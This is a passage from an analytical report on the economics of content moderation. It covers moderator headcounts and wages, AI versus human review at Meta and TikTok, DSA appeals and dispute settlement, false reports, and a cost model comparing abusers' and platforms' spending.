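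More abuse of the same kind would not be very expensive to review. In the English sample, 58 of 30,000 tweets were hateful, which suggests about 97,000 hateful tweets a day across the platform. If abusers doubled that number without changing their style, reviewers would have at most 97,000 more tweets to judge each day, and probably closer to 18,000, since under a fifth of hateful tweets drew 80 percent of the engagement. At 60 cents each, the extra reviews would cost between $4 million and $21 million a year. The total cost of review would not double, because most of the tweets that reviewers read are not hateful and their number would stay the same.

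Subtler abuse costs much more to find because reviewers have to look further down the list. Reviewing each additional 1 percent of English tweets, about 500,000 a day, would cost about $110 million a year. That is more than the $66 million that was enough to prevent 80 percent of exposure in the original simulation.

The ranking formula makes this worse. If an openly hateful tweet scores 0.8 and gets 10 interactions in its first ten minutes, a subtle tweet that scores 0.2 would need 14,640 interactions in the same time to rank as high. Very few tweets spread that fast, so reviewers would almost never see the subtle one.

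Abusers could also spread their audience over more posts. One tweet with 100 interactions costs the platform 60 cents to judge. Ten differently worded tweets with 10 interactions each reach about as many people but cost $6 to judge, and each ranks only about half as high.

Ranking by engagement works worst for harassment of one person. The logarithm of one is zero, so a tweet without any likes, replies or shares scores zero however hateful it is. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce the number of times people see hate speech, but the librarian reads all forty messages, and each can do harm without a single like. A platform that ranks by engagement therefore has to find this kind of harassment another way, such as through reports from the people targeted.

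Other changes since 2022 help platforms. The simulation relied on publicly available classifiers, while platforms can now add newer language models and their own data on accounts. Better ranking would reduce the number of innocent posts that people have to read, and reading those posts is the largest part of the cost. The simulation doesn't account for abusers adapting or classifiers improving, so the 80 percent figure is best read as an estimate for the mix of abuse in September 2022.

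### How many moderators there are

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, along with their qualifications and training, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). The table gives the totals for two companies.

| Company | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
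|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 6,287 (late 2023) | 3,738 (first half of 2026) | −41% |
| Meta | About 7,700 (March 2026) | About 5,900 (next report) | −23% |

TikTok's number of moderators first rose slightly, to 6,354 in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*), then fell to 5,807 in December 2024 (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*). The latest figure is 64 higher than the one for the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today, so the number must have fallen from 5,807 to 3,674 in about a year. TikTok has 189 million monthly users in the EU, so it now has one moderator for about every 50,000 users.

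Meta's figures come from a separate report by Social Media Today. Losing 1,800 moderators means losing the capacity to decide between 1.1 and 1.4 million items a day, assuming all of them were working and each decided 600 to 800.

The companies count moderators differently. X, formerly Twitter, once listed 1,849 moderators in its EU report but explained that they did not work only on EU matters, according to Social Media Today. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the EU's new common format and found problems with the data from all eight of the largest social media platforms. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people. Staff numbers were not among the study's main tests, but small differences between them are not a reliable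 basis for comparison.

Total moderator counts can also hide languages with hardly any staff. TikTok had no moderators for Maltese or Irish in the first half of 2024, and it had cut the number for English, French and German while adding staff not assigned to a language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation* compares six platforms. A summary of *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* reports that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic have far fewer moderators than English for the same amount of content.

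X had 12 moderators who spoke Arabic and two who spoke Hebrew when the Israel-Hamas war began in October 2023, according to the Daily Dot. If the Arabic speakers spent 31 percent of their time on hate speech, and three of them judged each tweet, they could review about 1,000 tweets a day. People posted about 12 million Arabic tweets on the day that Tonneau and colleagues studied, so it is unsurprising that the simulation found almost no benefit.

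### What moderators earn in different countries

Companies rarely publish what they or their contractors pay moderators, so Tonneau and colleagues estimated a wage for each language. They used the amount that buys as much in a reference country as $20 buys in the United States. The last column of the table again assumes three reviewers at 100 tweets an hour.

| Language | Reference country | Estimated hourly wage | Cost per decision |
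|---|---|---|---|
| English | United States | $20.00 | 60 cents |
| French | France | $15.67 | 47 cents |
| German | Germany | $15.15 | 45 cents |
| Spanish | Mexico | $10.94 | 33 cents |
| Portuguese | Brazil | $9.60 | 29 cents |
| Indonesian | Indonesia | $6.96 | 21 cents |
| Turkish | Turkey | $5.88 | 18 cents |
| Arabic | Egypt | $4.53 | 14 cents |

Actual pay could be well above or below these estimates, because it depends on the local job market as well as on prices. The researchers' own annotators earned a similar range, between $5 and $24 an hour, depending on their country and experience. Pay also depends on where the reviewers are, not just on the language they review. A platform can have Spanish posts reviewed in Spain or Mexico, and English posts in Kenya. Dupré notes that Meta has outsourced moderation to Kenya to save money.

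A lower cost per decision doesn't always mean a lower cost per abusive post found. A decision in Arabic costs less than a quarter as much as one in English, but because the ranking is poor, reviewers need many more decisions to find each hateful tweet. Moving work abroad can also take it away from people who would notice what a local post implies, which matters little for a slur but a great deal for the pool post.

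### Where software already decides

The table shows which kinds of abuse on Facebook still depended on people before the latest change. It covers posts removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, with shares calculated from Meta's counts.

| Type of violation | Posts removed | Removed by automation |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Fraud and deception | 0.6 million | 54% |
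| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All violations | 23.8 million | 81% |

Automation handled four in five removals, mainly because nearly half of all removals were spam, but people made about 85 percent of those for bullying and harassment. Whether a remark is bullying often depends on who is speaking to whom, and whether a threat is serious depends on the situation. Meta also had people review every legal notice from users except duplicates, to which it applied the first decision.

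Like any count of removals, these shares leave out the abuse that stayed up.

### TikTok and Meta cut their reviewers

TikTok cut trust and safety jobs in both 2025 and 2026. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports that the company laid off at least a dozen employees in Singapore in February 2025 and began a new global round around the start of July 2026. Bloomberg reported about 300 job losses in Dublin. Those cuts came after the period covered by TikTok's latest EU figure, so the next figure may be lower.

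TikTok described the 2026 cuts as part of a reorganisation that would bring parts of its workforce together in fewer places, and did not attribute them to AI. Some of the fall in its European headcount may therefore be due to work moving elsewhere, although the company also said it would keep using new technology for safety.

Meta has been more open about replacing people. It is cutting back on the human review it has paid outside firms such as Accenture to do, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that Meta wanted to raise AI's share of review from 50 to 90 percent by the end of the year. Despite its headline, Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) describes this as a share of review tasks, not staff. According to The News International's *Why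 Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), the target applies to specific content formats.

Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, in spring 2026 and moved another 7,000 employees to other work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that the losses included members of the teams that deal with abuse, and warns that weaker moderation will hurt users there most.

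When AI takes over simple cases, the number of cases left for people falls by more than the staff time needed, because subtle abuse takes longer to review. Suppose people now decide 500 cases, of which 400 are simple and take 36 seconds each, and 100 are subtle and take three minutes each. The work takes nine hours. If AI takes over the 400 simple cases, people have 80 percent fewer cases but still need five hours, which is 44 percent less time. A manager who cut the staff by 80 percent would leave reviewers with about 65 seconds for each subtle case.

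### Meta's tests and its employees' accounts

Meta defends the change by citing the tests in which its new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Dupré summarises a different account that employees gave The Guardian in November 2026. They described "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Others said users now find it harder to get wrongful removals reversed.

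Meta's view of the change may reflect its wish to justify heavy spending on AI, and the employees' view may reflect that they have watched colleagues lose their jobs and hear mainly about the cases that go wrong. The employees' evidence that teams have shrunk is good, because people know whether their colleagues have left, but it is weaker on whether mistakes have become more common, because that requires counting the mistakes.

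Meta did count, but it has published only the averages. A simple example with invented numbers shows how much an average can conceal.

| | Cases | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 900 | 40 | 22 |
| Subtle | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 52 |

Here AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall but 50 percent more on subtle cases. Similarly, good results in English could outweigh poor ones in languages with fewer posts in the overall figure. The comparison also depends on how much time the human reviewers had. A system that outperforms people reviewing 100 cases an hour might not outperform people who have three minutes for each.

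### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The public figures don't show which of the two accounts is right. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* introduced global figures for precision. If precision fell as AI took over more of the work, that would support the employees' account. But the published figures combine human and AI decisions, and they leave out the abuse that Meta fails to remove.

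Facebook's figures for bullying and harassment in the EU fell by about 30 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and its figures for hate speech fell by about 19 percent, according to Social Media Today. There may have been less abuse, Meta may have caught less of it, or people may have used Facebook less.

Decisions by outside bodies are more independent. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that Appeals Centre Europe found platforms wrong in more than 1,700 cases. These cases come only from people who complained, so they can't be used to estimate how often platforms' decisions are wrong overall.

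A better test would start with a sample of all posts, including those no filter had flagged. It would include extra posts from the categories and languages where mistakes seem most likely. Meta would give the same posts to its AI system and to human reviewers with enough time to read the context. Several native speakers from outside the company would then judge each post without knowing either decision. Meta would have to publish separate figures for wrongful removals and missed violations, for each language and for explicit and subtle abuse.

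Such a test is affordable. Tonneau and colleagues collected 1.6 million labels, which would cost about $320,000 at 20 cents each. If the AI system matched or beat the human reviewers on both subtle posts in Arabic and explicit ones in English, the employees' complaints would mostly be about a badly managed transition. If it did worse on the subtle posts, Meta could still use it for spam and nudity but would need to keep enough reviewers for the rest.

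## Appeals and complaints: how many there are and what they cost

Removing a post can lead to more work for a platform, because the author can appeal. Authors appeal far more often when the rule requires judgement. In the EU in the first half of 2025, Facebook received about 36 appeals for every 1,000 posts it removed as spam, 214 for hateful conduct, and 230 for bullying, according to counts from Meta.

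Ambiguous posts therefore add to the cost of both review and appeals. Reviewers take longer over them and make more mistakes, and more authors object, either because the platform was wrong or because they read the rule differently. Platforms also pay for further reviews when they leave a post up. In the same six months, people whose reports Facebook had rejected asked for another review 1.9 million times, and about 10 percent of those requests led to a removal. Authors appealed 2.3 million times.

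### What EU law requires

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to send a statement of reasons to anyone whose post or account it restricts. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement has to give the facts behind the decision, the rule or law that applies, whether the platform used automation, and how the user can appeal or seek other redress. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million of these statements that eight large social platforms filed in a public database in the second half of 2025.

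Article 20 lets users complain to the platform free of charge. Although software can remove a post on its own, the platform must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means", as quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The article doesn't set a minimum for the time staff must spend on a complaint. Meta's median time to decide a complaint on Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours, so a typical complaint can't have received a long investigation.

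Under Article 21 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute settlement body for free or nearly free. If the body sides with the user, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If it sides with the platform, the user doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. The platform must cooperate with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

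*Obligations for providers of online platforms*, a summary by Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission, explains that under Article 23 a platform may, after a warning, temporarily stop handling complaints from people who often submit clearly unfounded ones.

Compliance is uneven. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* lists Articles 20 and 23 among the articles that most often received a negative opinion from outside auditors.

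### How many people appeal

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in the Act's first two years and that platforms reversed 30 percent of them. The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the largest platforms' reports for that period and found 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Platforms reversed their decisions at least in part in 39 percent of these cases. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but gave no outcomes.

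The table shows EU figures for several services. The Instagram figures come from Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), and those for the second half of the year come from Maynard.

| Service | Period | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, removed posts | Jan–Jun 2025 | 2.3 million | 35% |
| Facebook, closed accounts | Jan–Jun 2025 | 3.8 million | 23% |
| Instagram, removed posts | Jan–Jun 2025 | 1.5 million | 37% |
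| Instagram, closed accounts | Jan–Jun 2025 | 11.9 million | 39% |
| TikTok, all complaints | Jul–Dec 2025 | 15.4 million | 46% |
| YouTube, all complaints | Jul–Dec 2025 | 7.0 million | 10% |
| Snapchat, all complaints | Jul–Dec 2025 | 0.1 million | 12% |

Instagram received eight times as many appeals over closed accounts as over removed posts, probably because losing an account can mean losing years of photographs or a source of income. Automattic, the smaller company that owns Tumblr, approved 42 percent of about 8,300 user appeals, so high reversal rates are not limited to the largest companies.

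Appeal rates are harder to compare, because platforms' own counts of their decisions don't match those in the public database. TikTok reported 259 million actions under its rules in the second half of 2025, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 169 million in the database. TikTok's 15.4 million complaints come to 60 per 1,000 actions on the higher count and 91 on the lower one.

### The cost per 1,000 removals

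Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025 are detailed enough for a worked example. The costs below assume that a reviewer spends 36 seconds (20 cents) on a spam appeal and three minutes ($1) on one about hateful conduct or bullying. For appeals under all rules together, the assumed cost is 50 cents each.

| Per 1,000 posts removed | Spam | Hateful conduct | Bullying and harassment | All rules |
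|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by people | 6 | 509 | 853 | 187 |
| Cost of those decisions | $1 | $509 | $853 | $94 |
| Appeals | 36 | 214 | 230 | 95 |
| Posts restored | 10 | 25 | 40 | 33 |
| Cost of appeals | $7 | $214 | $230 | $47 |

The match between appeals and removals is approximate, because some appeals concern posts that Facebook removed before January.

When a person removes a hateful post, the first review costs $1 and a possible appeal adds about 21 cents on average. When software removes the post for a fraction of a cent, those 21 cents are nearly the whole cost. A platform considering a cheap model for subtle posts should therefore budget for appeals as well as inference. If the model makes more mistakes than people do, the appeal rate will probably rise.

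At 50 cents each, Facebook's 2.3 million appeals over removed posts would cost about $1.1 million, and the 45.3 million complaints Maynard reports would cost about $23 million, spread over all the largest platforms. These totals are small for companies this large, and both could be overestimates, since the law lets software handle most of an appeal as long as it doesn't decide alone.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

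Facebook restored 35 percent of the removed posts that users appealed. People who think they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal, so this is not the error rate for all removals. Of every 1,000 removals, Facebook reversed 33 after an appeal and upheld about 62. Nobody appealed the other 905, and the appeal figures don't measure how many of those were mistakes. Meta also points out that some of the restored posts had not been removed by mistake.

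Appeals can still set a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by Meta employees, show how. If a platform reverses R removals, and a share ε (epsilon) of those reversals are not real admissions of error, for example because the user supplied new evidence, then

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × R

In their example, a platform removes a million posts, reverses 47,000 of those removals and has promised an error rate of at most 3 percent. It has broken the promise unless more than 36 percent of the reversals were made for reasons other than admitting an error. This holds no matter which users appeal, because the reversals that did admit an error set a minimum, and wrongful removals that nobody appeals can only add to it.

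TikTok reported that 97.6 percent of its automated removals were correct, which implies an error rate of 2.4 percent. In the same period it reversed about 7.1 million decisions, or 2.8 percent of the 259 million actions in its own report. The two figures look inconsistent, possibly because they cover different decisions. TikTok's complaints may include some from people whose reports it rejected, for instance, while its accuracy figure covers only automated decisions. Agarwal and colleagues argue that when reversals conflict with a measured accuracy figure, they mainly cast doubt on the measurement. If the platform had set an accuracy target in advance, the conflict would show that it had missed the target, but the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to set one.

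The same reasoning gives a very weak minimum for missed abuse. Facebook removed about 190,000 posts after people complained that it had left them up. It estimated that its automated systems had a recall of 52 percent in the second half of 2025. If that rate applied to all its removals, Facebook would have missed about 21 million posts in those six months, around 110 times the minimum.

Appeals are least informative about subtle posts. Facebook restored 55 percent of appealed nudity posts but only 12 percent of appealed hateful-conduct posts. Facebook may be more accurate about hateful conduct, perhaps because people make more of those decisions. Or the reviewer who hears the appeal may read a vague rule the same way as the one who removed the post, and so confirm the mistake.

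### Disputes that leave the platform

Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that gives cases a fresh reading, overturned 35 (45 percent) of the 77 hate speech removals it could examine between April 2025 and March 2026. It disagreed with 70 percent of 1,433 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, but with only 37 percent of 79 decisions to leave up posts reported as harassment. People chose which cases to submit, so these rates don't apply to moderation decisions in general, but they suggest that readers outside the company often interpret its hate speech rules differently.

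The centre received more than 24,000 disputes in that year. About 12,400 were within its scope, and it had decided 10,285 by the end of March, taking an average of 65 days each. In 72 percent of its decisions, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had failed to send it the content. This happened in nearly all disputes about suspended accounts.

By Maynard's count, outside bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025, and 85.5 percent went against the platform. Maynard wonders whether stronger cases are the ones that reach this stage or platforms judge themselves too kindly. Default decisions may also matter. At Appeals Centre Europe, 88 percent of decisions went against the platform if defaults are counted, but 59 percent did if they are excluded. Much of the 85.5 percent may therefore come from defaults caused by missing paperwork.

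The Act caps fees at the settlement body's costs without naming an amount, and the centre's report doesn't give its charges to platforms. At an assumed $100 per case, the centre's 10,285 decisions would have cost platforms about $1 million. All 14,989 outside disputes that users submitted in the second half of 2025 would have cost $1.5 million. In this example, a dispute costs 200 times as much as a 50-cent appeal, but users submitted only about one dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints.

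A platform that ignores a case loses by default and so still owes the fee. Paying may still be cheaper than retrieving the content, particularly as the platform can also ignore the decision. Meta implemented 32 percent of the 491 decisions it received about Facebook in the first half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe issued more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

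Meta's users can also appeal to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its hardest cases. The Board chooses a small number of cases and uses them to recommend changes to the rules. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the Board has taken up account-level enforcement for the first time. The Board can't handle thousands of disputes one by one, but one good ruling on a vague rule could prevent that many.

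### Complaints that cost almost nothing to write

A model can draft a complaint for about 0.03 cents, but reviewing it costs the platform between 20 cents and $1. How much damage this gap allows depends on the kind of complaint.

The number of appeals is limited because people can appeal only decisions about their own posts and accounts, or about posts they have reported. If everyone whose Facebook post was removed in the EU in the first half of 2025 had appealed, the number of appeals would have risen from 2.3 million to 23.8 million and their cost from $1.1 million to $11.9 million, a tenfold increase that Meta could afford.

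An appeal process may also leave little room for model-written text. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's process makes it hard for users to explain themselves or supply evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. If users can do little more than click a button to appeal, fluent text gives no advantage. If Meta had to accept explanations, honest users could describe context that a reviewer missed, but reviewers would have more to read. Reading a 200-word explanation takes about a minute, which adds 33 cents per appeal at $20 an hour.

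False reports have no comparable limit, because anyone can report anyone. Suppose forty accounts report the same post by the librarian. The platform can settle all forty reports with one decision, as Meta does with duplicate legal notices. If the accounts instead report 200 different posts of hers, five each, the platform has to make 200 decisions, which cost $40 at 20 cents each. The harasser pays $3.20 for the accounts and a few cents for the text. If reviewers get 2 percent of the decisions wrong, the platform removes four of her posts.

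People were sending false notices in bulk before language models became common. In a 2023 lawsuit, Google accused two people of using at least 65 accounts to send false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses to remove their competitors from its search results. Reviewing one notice per address at 50 cents each would have cost about $58,000.

Maynard counted 1.65 million suspensions under Article 23 for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, but only 438 for unfounded notices (reports of illegal content). YouTube alone made 1.52 million of the suspensions, so the total mostly reflects one company's policy. Facebook reported no volumes of either kind for the first half of the year. The low number for notices therefore doesn't show that false notices are rare. None of these figures separates complaints written by a model from those written by a person.

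A complaint can also fail without being abusive. Facebook users sent about 654,000 notices of illegal content in the first half of 2025, and about 19 percent led to a removal or restriction. Trusted flaggers, expert organisations whose notices get priority under the Act, sent 401, and 317 of those (79 percent) led to removals. Meta couldn't assign another 339 of their notices to Facebook or Instagram, and none of these led to a removal. At $1 a review, Meta spent about $5 for each successful notice from ordinary users and $1.26 for each one from trusted flaggers. The trusted flagger figure rises to $2.33 if all 339 unassigned notices belonged to Facebook.

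A large number of complaints from one source is a poor sign that the source is misusing the appeals system. After a Champions League match in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. Appeals Centre Europe had reviewed 20 of them by the time of its report and agreed with Vigilia Tech on every one. A limit on bulk complaints would have blocked these disputes along with abusive ones.

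### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act doesn't cover text such as the pool post. But a false removal request can itself be subtle abuse, because it is polite, follows the required form and targets somebody's lawful picture.

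The person making the request has to identify the image, sign a short statement of good faith and give contact details. A model can prepare all this in seconds. The platform's task is harder because nobody can tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a platform that misses the deadline, while the Act protects a platform from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith.

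If a proper check costs $5 and one removal request in ten is false, checking ten requests costs $50 and saves one lawful image. Removing all ten images without checking costs the platform almost nothing, so it will remove everything unless it values that one image at more than $50. Requiring more proof would reduce false requests, but it would also delay help for real victims, who are harmed for as long as the image stays up.

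The EU transparency figures don't cover requests under the American law, so they can't show how many are false.

### Help for users with a good case

Complaints that are easy to write also help people whom a platform has wronged. If Facebook's precision in the EU was 96 percent, as it reported for automated decisions in the second half of 2025, about 950,000 of its 23.8 million removals in the first half were mistakes. If it was 91 percent, the figure Meta later gave for Facebook worldwide, about 2.1 million were. Facebook restored 786,000 posts after appeals. Even if all of those removals were mistakes, these estimates leave between 170,000 and 1.4 million wrongful removals in place.

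Some of these users didn't care enough to appeal, but others probably didn't understand the notice or know they could appeal. A model can explain the rule, find the right form and draft the complaint. It can also translate. Appeals Centre Europe considers posts in most EU languages but accepts its forms in only seven, so a Slovak user has to complete the form in a foreign language.

Some evidence suggests that AI already directs people to complaint procedures. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, dealt with 3,490 cases in 2025, up 54 percent from 2,264 the year before. The Ombudsman's office attributes part of the rise to AI tools that suggest the Ombudsman to people looking for help, according to Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (2026).

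If all 1.4 million users in the higher estimate had appealed, reviewing their appeals at 50 cents each would have cost Meta about $700,000. The greater expense would come from users without a case who also started appealing. A platform could limit this expense by ranking complaints by how often each person's earlier ones had succeeded, much as it already prioritizes trusted flaggers. People complaining for the first time would have no record, so the platform would have to reserve some reviewer time for them.

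## A worked comparison of the abuser's and the platform's costs

Two formulas combine the costs of writing, accounts, filters, review and appeals. The first gives the abuser's cost per post that people see, and the second gives the platform's cost for each additional abusive post. Both leave out the costs of starting a campaign, gaining followers and drafting a rule, as well as the harm to users.

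### What the abuser pays

The abuser's cost per surviving post is

(g + a/k) / (1 − d)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | Cost of writing one post | 44 cents by hand, 0.2 cents by model | Musser |
| a | Price of one account | 10 cents | University of Cambridge |
| k | Posts an account makes before the platform closes it | 20 | Assumed |
| d | Share of posts removed before anyone sees them | 0 to begin with | Assumed |

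The numerator, g + a/k, is the cost of sending one post. Dividing by 1 − d accounts for posts that the platform removes before people see them. If it removes half of the abuser's posts this way, the abuser has to send two for every one that people see.

With no removals, a post written by hand costs 44.5 cents, including half a cent for the account. A post written by a model costs 0.7 cents, 71 percent of which is for the account. $1,000 used to buy about 2,250 posts and now buys about 143,000.

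The 0.2 cents for writing is a 2023 price. Using a small model at the end of 2026 cuts that to 0.03 cents, but the total falls only to 0.53 cents because the account still costs half a cent per post. An operator who pays someone to check every draft spends about 12.5 cents per post.

Market prices suggest that the 0.7 cents is realistic. In an experiment for a NATO-accredited research centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought fake activity on their own harmless posts (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). They paid €121 for 17,442 comments on advertisements, or about 0.7 euro cents each, including the text and accounts. The close match is partly luck, because sellers delivered more than three times the expected number of comments on Instagram and none on TikTok. A bulk comment may also take less work than an original post.

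### How long accounts last

The value of 20 for k is a guess, and it matters much more now than when people wrote every post.

| Posts per account (k) | Written by hand | Written by a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 cents | 10.2 cents |
| 5 | 46 cents | 2.2 cents |
| 20 | 44.5 cents | 0.7 cents |
| 100 | 44.1 cents | 0.3 cents |

A harasser who sends the librarian forty messages, each from a different account, is in the top row. Models make those messages about five times cheaper, compared with 64 times cheaper for an operator whose accounts last 20 posts.

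The NATO experiment also gives some evidence about k. The researchers identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered the activity they bought, and checked five weeks later which ones remained. An average of 50 percent were gone across seven platforms, up from 13 percent in 2024. X had removed 82 percent and TikTok 4 percent. If an account faces the same risk of removal every day, these figures imply an average life of about 20 days on X and about 50 days at the seven-platform average. An account that posts once a day would therefore make about 20 posts on X, which matches the value assumed for k, and more on most of the other platforms.

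These accounts sold likes and comments, and platforms may treat accounts that post abuse differently. Twitter's low suspension rate for hate speech in 2022 doesn't show whether they do, because most people who posted it were probably ordinary users with one account each.

### How much early removal helps

If the platform removes 90 percent of posts before anyone sees them, the abuser's cost rises from 0.7 cents to 7 cents per surviving post. To bring it back to the 44.5 cents that a handwritten post costs, the platform would have to remove 98.4 percent.

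Closing accounts makes this much easier. If the platform closes an account the first time it catches a post, as in the earlier example, and always does so before anyone sees the post, a better filter both raises d and lowers k.

| Share of posts caught | Posts per account | Cost per surviving post |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 2.75 cents |
| 60% | 1.7 | 15.5 cents |
| 81% | 1.2 | About 44 cents |
| 90% | 1.1 | 92 cents |

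Catching 81 percent of posts is enough to cancel the saving from model-written text. A good filter might catch that share of slurs or known scam links, but the filters in *SoftHateBench* caught a far smaller share of the reasoned arguments. The rule would also be harsh, because an honest user would lose their account after one mistake by the filter.

According to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), more than 96 percent of the content that its software removed in 2024 had no views. This figure doesn't include content the software missed. If software catches 60 percent of explicit posts, d is about 0.58 (0.60 × 0.96). TikTok automatically removes the clearest violations, such as nudity, and relies on people to review content that needs more context, including hate speech and harassment. For subtle abuse, d is therefore probably close to zero.

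### What one more abusive post costs the platform

The platform's cost for one more abusive post is

s + f·h + u·q·c

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | Cost of screening a post | 0.003 cents | Xiong and colleagues |
| f | Chance that the post goes to review | 0.5 | Tonneau and colleagues |
| h | Cost of a review | 60 cents by people, 0.07 cents by a model | Tonneau and colleagues; Xiong and colleagues |
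| u | Chance that the platform removes the post | 0.4 | Assumed |
| q | Chance that the author appeals a removal | 0.214 | Facebook, hateful conduct, EU |
| c | Cost of deciding an appeal | $1 | Assumed |

To calculate u, we assume that half of the posts reach review and that reviewers remove 80 percent of those. The table below shows the total costs.

| Cost per abusive post | People review | A model reviews |
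|---|---|---|
| Screening | 0.003 cents | 0.003 cents |
| Review | 30 cents | 0.035 cents |
| Total before appeals | 30 cents | 0.038 cents |
| Appeals, decided by people | 8.6 cents | 8.6 cents |
| Total | 38.6 cents | 8.6 cents |

When people wrote and reviewed every post, the abuser paid 44.5 cents and the platform 30 cents before appeals. When models write and people review, the abuser pays 0.7 cents and the platform still pays 30 cents, 43 times as much. If models also review, the platform pays about one-eighteenth of what the abuser pays.

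These ratios show how much work an abuser can create with a given budget. The 143,000 model-written posts that $1,000 buys would cost about $43,000 to review with people or $54 with a model, before appeals. The ratios don't determine who wins, because a large platform can afford to spend 43 times as much as a lone harasser.

### Why the average cost is so much higher

A platform using human reviewers spends about $13 on average to find a hateful post, but each additional hateful post raises its costs by only 30 cents. The difference comes from the innocent posts that reviewers also have to read.

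In the earlier example, 2,900 of a million posts are hateful. Reviewers read the 32,000 posts with the highest scores and find 1,450 hateful ones, about one in 22. At 60 cents a review, plus screening for the whole million, each hateful post costs $13.26 to find. If a model does the reviewing instead, each costs about 4 cents to find, and more than half of that is for screening.

Suppose an abuser doubles the number of hateful posts by adding 2,900 similar ones. Generating them with a model costs about $20. Half of them score high enough for review, so the platform pays $870 for 1,450 more reviews. Its total bill rises from $19,230 to $20,100, less than 5 percent, because the number of innocent posts has not changed. The average cost of finding a hateful post falls to $6.93, even though the platform spends more and users see more hate.

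A platform could also keep its staff at 32,000 reviews and stop slightly higher up the list. It would then pay nothing beyond the large expense of having a review system at all, and at most about 130 hateful posts that it would otherwise have reviewed would go unread.

### Whether a model's decision can stand

The 4-cent figure assumes that nobody has to correct the model. Suppose a model decides all 32,000 cases alone and removes 80 percent of the hateful posts, or 1,160. The next table shows the effect of wrongly removing some of the 30,550 innocent posts. It assumes that everyone whose post the model removes is equally likely to appeal, that people decide the appeals at a cost of $1 each, and that every innocent author who appeals succeeds.

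| Innocent posts wrongly removed | Number | Total cost per hateful post removed | Wrongful removals left after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 306 | 32 cents | 240 |
| 5% | 1,528 | 54 cents | 1,201 |
| 20% | 6,110 | $1.39 | 4,802 |

Human moderators who never made mistakes would cost about $13.50 per hateful post, including appeals. Even the worst model here costs far less, but it removes more than five innocent posts for every hateful one. A platform that looked only at its own costs would still choose the model, because most people whose posts it wrongly removes don't appeal. For nine in ten removals to be right, the model could remove only about one in 237 of these innocent posts.

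Paying for a larger model may not solve this. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a cheap moderation model on 142,658 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Only the strongest of 14 leading models was clearly more accurate, and the cheap one cost between a tenth and a thousandth as much. Levi and colleagues found that small versions of GPT and Gemini judged videos as accurately as larger ones. These results support a low value for h, but a cheap model can match an expensive one and still be too inaccurate to work alone.

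A platform can let the model decide most cases and send the doubtful ones to people. If people always decide correctly, a review is worth paying for when

chance that the model is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of a review

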